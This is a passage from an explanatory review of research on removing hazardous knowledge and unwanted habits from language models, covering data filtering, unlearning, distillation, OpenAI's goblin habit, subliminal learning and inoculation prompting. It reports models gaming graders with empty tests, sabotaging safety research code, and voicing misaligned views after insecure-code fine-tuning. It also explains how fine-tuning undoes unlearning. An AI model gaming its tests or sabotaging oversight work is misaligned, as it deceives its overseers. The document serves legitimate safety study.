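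O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to prepare, even though they are harmless.

A filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading a particular paper's summary. Filtered models did well with the summary in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, because that method disrupts the processing of the topic as well as the memory of it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and the summary together. The filtered model's ability to use supplied facts matters less than it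 may seem, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. A company that runs its own model could even use this ability to give only trusted users access to the knowledge, by connecting a database on the topic for them.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other teams filtered out toxic text and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness requires no particular knowledge and can still be learned from filtered data.

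### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is on the unwanted topic. A model can learn the topic from many such sentences in the documents that are kept. GPT-2's developers trained it on documents in English, yet it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

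They needed labels for single tokens, which nobody had. They took a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on an existing model and asked a language model to pick out the features related to medicine, about 600 in all. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. Running the autoencoder over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it. The autoencoder was useful for finding the topic's vocabulary, while the classifier, an ordinary probe, did the large-scale detection with a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

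Training can either keep the medical tokens as input without teaching the model to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker. Replacing them, which Rathi and Radford call removal, worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

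The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The smallest model in the study used roughly 1/900 as much computation as the largest, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line below the range of the experiments. However, other results support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and about as well as before in other subjects.

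Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much as the model unlearned with RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately discarded too much, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance the two kinds of error. Medicine is also a broader topic than hazardous biology, and more of it appears in passing in documents about other subjects.

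A model can learn to recognise and refuse questions about a topic without knowing the topic. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered other questions normally. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which would also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

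### Confining a topic to removable weights

Every filter misses some unwanted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model train on such text but steer what it learns into weights that the researchers can later delete. Caruana similarly kept the asthma column in the pneumonia data so that the model would learn the misleading pattern there, where it could be found and removed.

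Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of each layer for the topic. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training then treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as on the topic changes only the reserved weights.
- Some text labelled as off the topic passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
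- All other text changes any weights, as in normal training.

At the end, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates missed labels. The reserved weights soon become the part of the model that handles the topic, so even unlabelled text on the topic mostly changes those weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the final model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but knew about as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

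They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning restored that knowledge to normal in 350 steps, compared with only 50 for a model that had undergone RMU. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, or 350 if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method was therefore about as durable as filtering, and it left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same level of general ability. It needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

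Developers also get two models from one training run. They could give the complete one to vetted biologists and release the other. But the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer hard questions about dangerous subjects.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model cannot filter its training data without starting again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution, based on an experiment that also explains much of the trouble with unlearning. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then fine-tuned the first until its outputs matched the second's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the first still learned it much faster, which shows that a model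 can keep knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs.

When they trained a new model with random weights to copy the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. A model trained only on another model's outputs learns the behavior in those outputs but little of the knowledge the other model has suppressed. This suggests a two-step procedure, called distillation after unlearning, which suppresses the topic with an ordinary unlearning method and then trains a new model to imitate the result. In some tests, the copy resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

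Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

The copy is unchanged when α is 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Intermediate values of α preserve some useful structure but leave more of the hidden knowledge in place, so a developer can choose how much computation to use for more durability. At its strongest setting, this version was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

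The copy can be no better than its teacher. In an arithmetic experiment meant to remove multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another unlearning method. Unlearning was also less durable in the copies made with RMU. The main tests used small models, including one with 100 million parameters for the language experiment, though copying also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions.

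### Cost, side effects and durability

| Method | Extra cost | Measured side effects | Durability under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | A short fine-tuning run | MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 52.8% in one test | 62–90% of lost accuracy returned |
| Unlearning aimed at minor components, combined with other techniques | A short fine-tuning run | Almost none | 9–18% returned |
| Filtering documents | Under 1% of training computation | None outside biology | 1.5 to 7 times as much fine-tuning as RMU |
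| Filtering tokens | A small fraction of training computation | Slightly weaker biology | 13 times as much as RMU |
| Removable weights | 5–6% more computation | Slightly weaker general ability | 7 times as much as RMU |
| Distillation after unlearning | 60–80% of the cost of retraining | Depends on the unlearned teacher | Close to perfect filtering |

The comparisons with RMU come from different models and topics, so small differences between rows mean little. The models were also small by current standards, with none above 8 billion parameters.

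Filtering comes closest to producing a model that never saw the data, though it misses some text. Token removal looks like the best choice for a topic scattered through ordinary writing. Document filtering is simpler and has the strongest evidence at a realistic scale for a narrow, technical topic. Removable weights are a good alternative where labels are unreliable or some users need the knowledge. All three take little extra compute, but the developer has to choose the topic before pretraining begins.

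For a model that already exists, distillation is the most convincing option, because the new weights never held the knowledge. The compute it requires is less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run. If they apply unlearning before that step, they avoid most of the extra compute. The original model still contains the hazardous knowledge, so the developer has to keep its weights private.

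## OpenAI's goblin habit: an unwanted pattern traced to a reward signal

Filtering hazardous text works only if developers know before training what to leave out. They can notice an unexpected habit only once a model has it, and then they have to trace the cause. OpenAI published a detailed example in April 2026, after its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

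### From a word count to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

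Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", for which the model was prompted to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high for Nerdy as for all other responses.

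Prompting for playful language could explain part of that gap by itself. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. An unbiased reward would have done so in roughly half. OpenAI does not say how large the difference in scores was, but even a small one can matter when training applies it repeatedly.

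The investigation relied on outputs and reward scores. As with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI reported no analysis of the model's weights or activations. The goblin habit was easier to trace than most because it involved a specific word that a computer could count.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But the model uses the same weights with every prompt, so training it with one prompt can change its answers with others.

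OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 0.1% to 0.8%, a rate of 0.001% without it would rise to about 0.008%. This explains how the habit could spread beyond the Nerdy personality and still be concentrated there.

Developers also reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which creates a loop. When rewarded answers mention goblins, the model mentions them more often, some of those answers become training examples, and the next round of training makes the word even more likely. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It has not said how much of the spread came from this loop and how much from direct transfer between prompts. Measuring each contribution would take separate training runs.

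In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the transfer in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Training with a playful mentor prompt, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, confined the habit much more, with the rate about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

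They argue that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when given no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under all prompts, so training under a prompt that brings out a similar persona changes what all the prompts share. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default values before any fine-tuning. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the further a prompt moved the activations, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama.

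Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. If a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the habit spread almost completely from later training under other prompts, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's loop may have worked in a similar way, because reused answers that mention goblins can end up in the training data for ordinary conversation. The comparison is loose, since Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with written examples and OpenAI's model learned it from a reward.

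### Three fixes at the source and one instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. They should have fallen by almost two-thirds even if the model had stayed the same, because people could no longer select the prompt that produced most of them. Retiring the personality removed the reason for the reward, but it could not undo what the model had already learned. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

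OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes deal with the cause of the habit, just as removing the faulty translated examples would deal with the cause of Claude's answers in the wrong language. OpenAI had to judge which creature words to filter, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

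GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instead added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full, bans mentions of goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the line appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub.

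The instruction is the simplest form of suppression. OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblins back, which deletes every line mentioning them from the instructions and starts Codex without those lines. This habit is harmless, but if it were dangerous, a fix that any user could delete would be a serious weakness.

The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), reported in July that an OpenAI researcher had declared the problem fixed in the next model, GPT-5.6, which would now mention goblins in moderation, when they were cute or appropriate. This would be expected if removing the reward and the data had worked, but the announcement included no figures, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways. A comparison of how often each model mentions goblins without any instruction about creatures would be much better evidence.

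### Traits that a word filter cannot find

Filtering the data relied on the habit being visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a preference that passed from one model to another through data in which it was not visible. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a copy that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

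They repeated the experiment with a model that gave harmful answers because of training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be the weighted sum w · x, and let the teacher be a copy whose weights have changed by d. A student with the original weights w learns to copy the teacher's output on some input x. Its error is d · x, so a training step of size η changes its weights by

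η (d · x) x

The dot product of this change and the teacher's own change d is η(d · x)², which is never negative, so no input can move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher. If d is (0.6, 0.2), x is (1, 1) and η is 0.1, both of the student's weights rise by 0.08. If the first weight controls a liking for owls, the student has acquired some of the teacher's liking from an input unrelated to owls.

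Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks that take one small training step. The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and in the experiments the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights.

If a goblin-prone model wrote training data for another model with the same starting weights, OpenAI's filter might therefore fail to remove the habit, even if it deleted every answer that mentioned a creature. It would be safer to discard everything the affected model wrote, or to use it only to train models with different starting weights. OpenAI has not said whether its successive models share starting weights, and its account can be explained without subliminal learning, since the fine-tuning data contained many visible mentions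 of goblins.

### Harmful habits that spread

The same kind of spread is more worrying when the rewarded or imitated behaviour is harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, which gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

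In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. Because the code was the same, the wider misbehaviour must have depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. Giving someone insecure code suggests malice only when the assistant does it secretly.

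Removing the bad examples is still the obvious remedy when developers can find them. But a training task may have flaws that nobody has noticed, or it may teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. The control experiment suggested that developers could keep the data from such tasks and change what the model learns from it.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and remove the request after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts. When the trained model was used without that instruction, it answered in English but still in capitals.

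They argue that the method works because the instruction leaves less for training to change. Suppose that without it the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish. Under the usual prediction loss, training raises the score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of answering in Spanish, so 1 − p starts at 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.10. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those. Tan and colleagues used the same approach to reduce emergent misalignment and the spread of traits by subliminal learning.

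MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tried it in a more realistic setting, using coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Their model learned to cheat the tests that graded its code. It also began to misbehave more widely, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Adding one line to the training prompt to make cheating acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks where it could.

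That result is useful, but it is closer to containing the bad behaviour than removing it, because Dubiński and colleagues found that repeating an inoculation prompt can bring the behaviour back. To use inoculation, OpenAI would have had to notice the goblins first, then add a line such as "You like to mention goblins" to the Nerdy training prompt.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to activations in *Persona Vectors*. They instruct a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. The trait's persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned, models that moved further along a trait's vector tended to show that trait more strongly afterward, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

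Preventative steering adds the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it once training ends. If the training examples call for a value of 3 along the flattery direction and the model starts at 0, ordinary training has to change the weights until they supply the 3. If the developer supplies it instead, the weights have little reason to change in that direction, and the value returns to about 0 when the developer removes the vector. (Real training is less exact than this.)

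Chen and colleagues compared preventative steering with training normally and subtracting the vector whenever the model is in use. Both reduced the unwanted trait, but subtraction tended to lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, while preventative steering mostly preserved it. Preventative steering also leaves nothing for a user to switch off later. If the model has not learned the trait, this comes closer to removal than an instruction does, though testing in ordinary conversation cannot rule out that some unusual prompt would still trigger the trait.

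### A penalty that does not name the habit

Zhao and colleagues propose a penalty that, unlike inoculation and preventative steering, does not require a developer to describe the habit in advance. While the model trains under a special prompt, the penalty discourages KL divergence between its answers under the default prompt and those of a frozen copy. In the goblin experiment with Llama, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. OpenAI could have used a similar penalty to confine the goblin habit to the Nerdy personality without first knowing that the habit existed.

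They also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning, where a faulty grader scored Qwen3-4B's solutions to programming problems. The grader accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error, so a model could get full marks by writing an empty test. The table shows true accuracy under the training prompt, and how often the model cheated under that prompt and under one that forbade cheating.

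| Training method | Accuracy | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Inoculation did poorly in this experiment, and its results varied widely between runs. The experiment measured cheating itself, while MacDiarmid and colleagues measured how much other misbehaviour followed from cheating, so this result does not contradict theirs. Most of the accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the drop in cheating is far too large to be chance.

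Surprisingly, the penalty stopped cheating even under the training prompt, where it did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has to produce a trick by chance before a reward can reinforce it, and that the penalty made this happen less often. Goblins may be harder to prevent this way, because the model already used the word occasionally, which gave the reward plenty of examples to reinforce. The penalty also uses the starting model as its standard, so if that model had already learned to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, the penalty would help preserve the habit.
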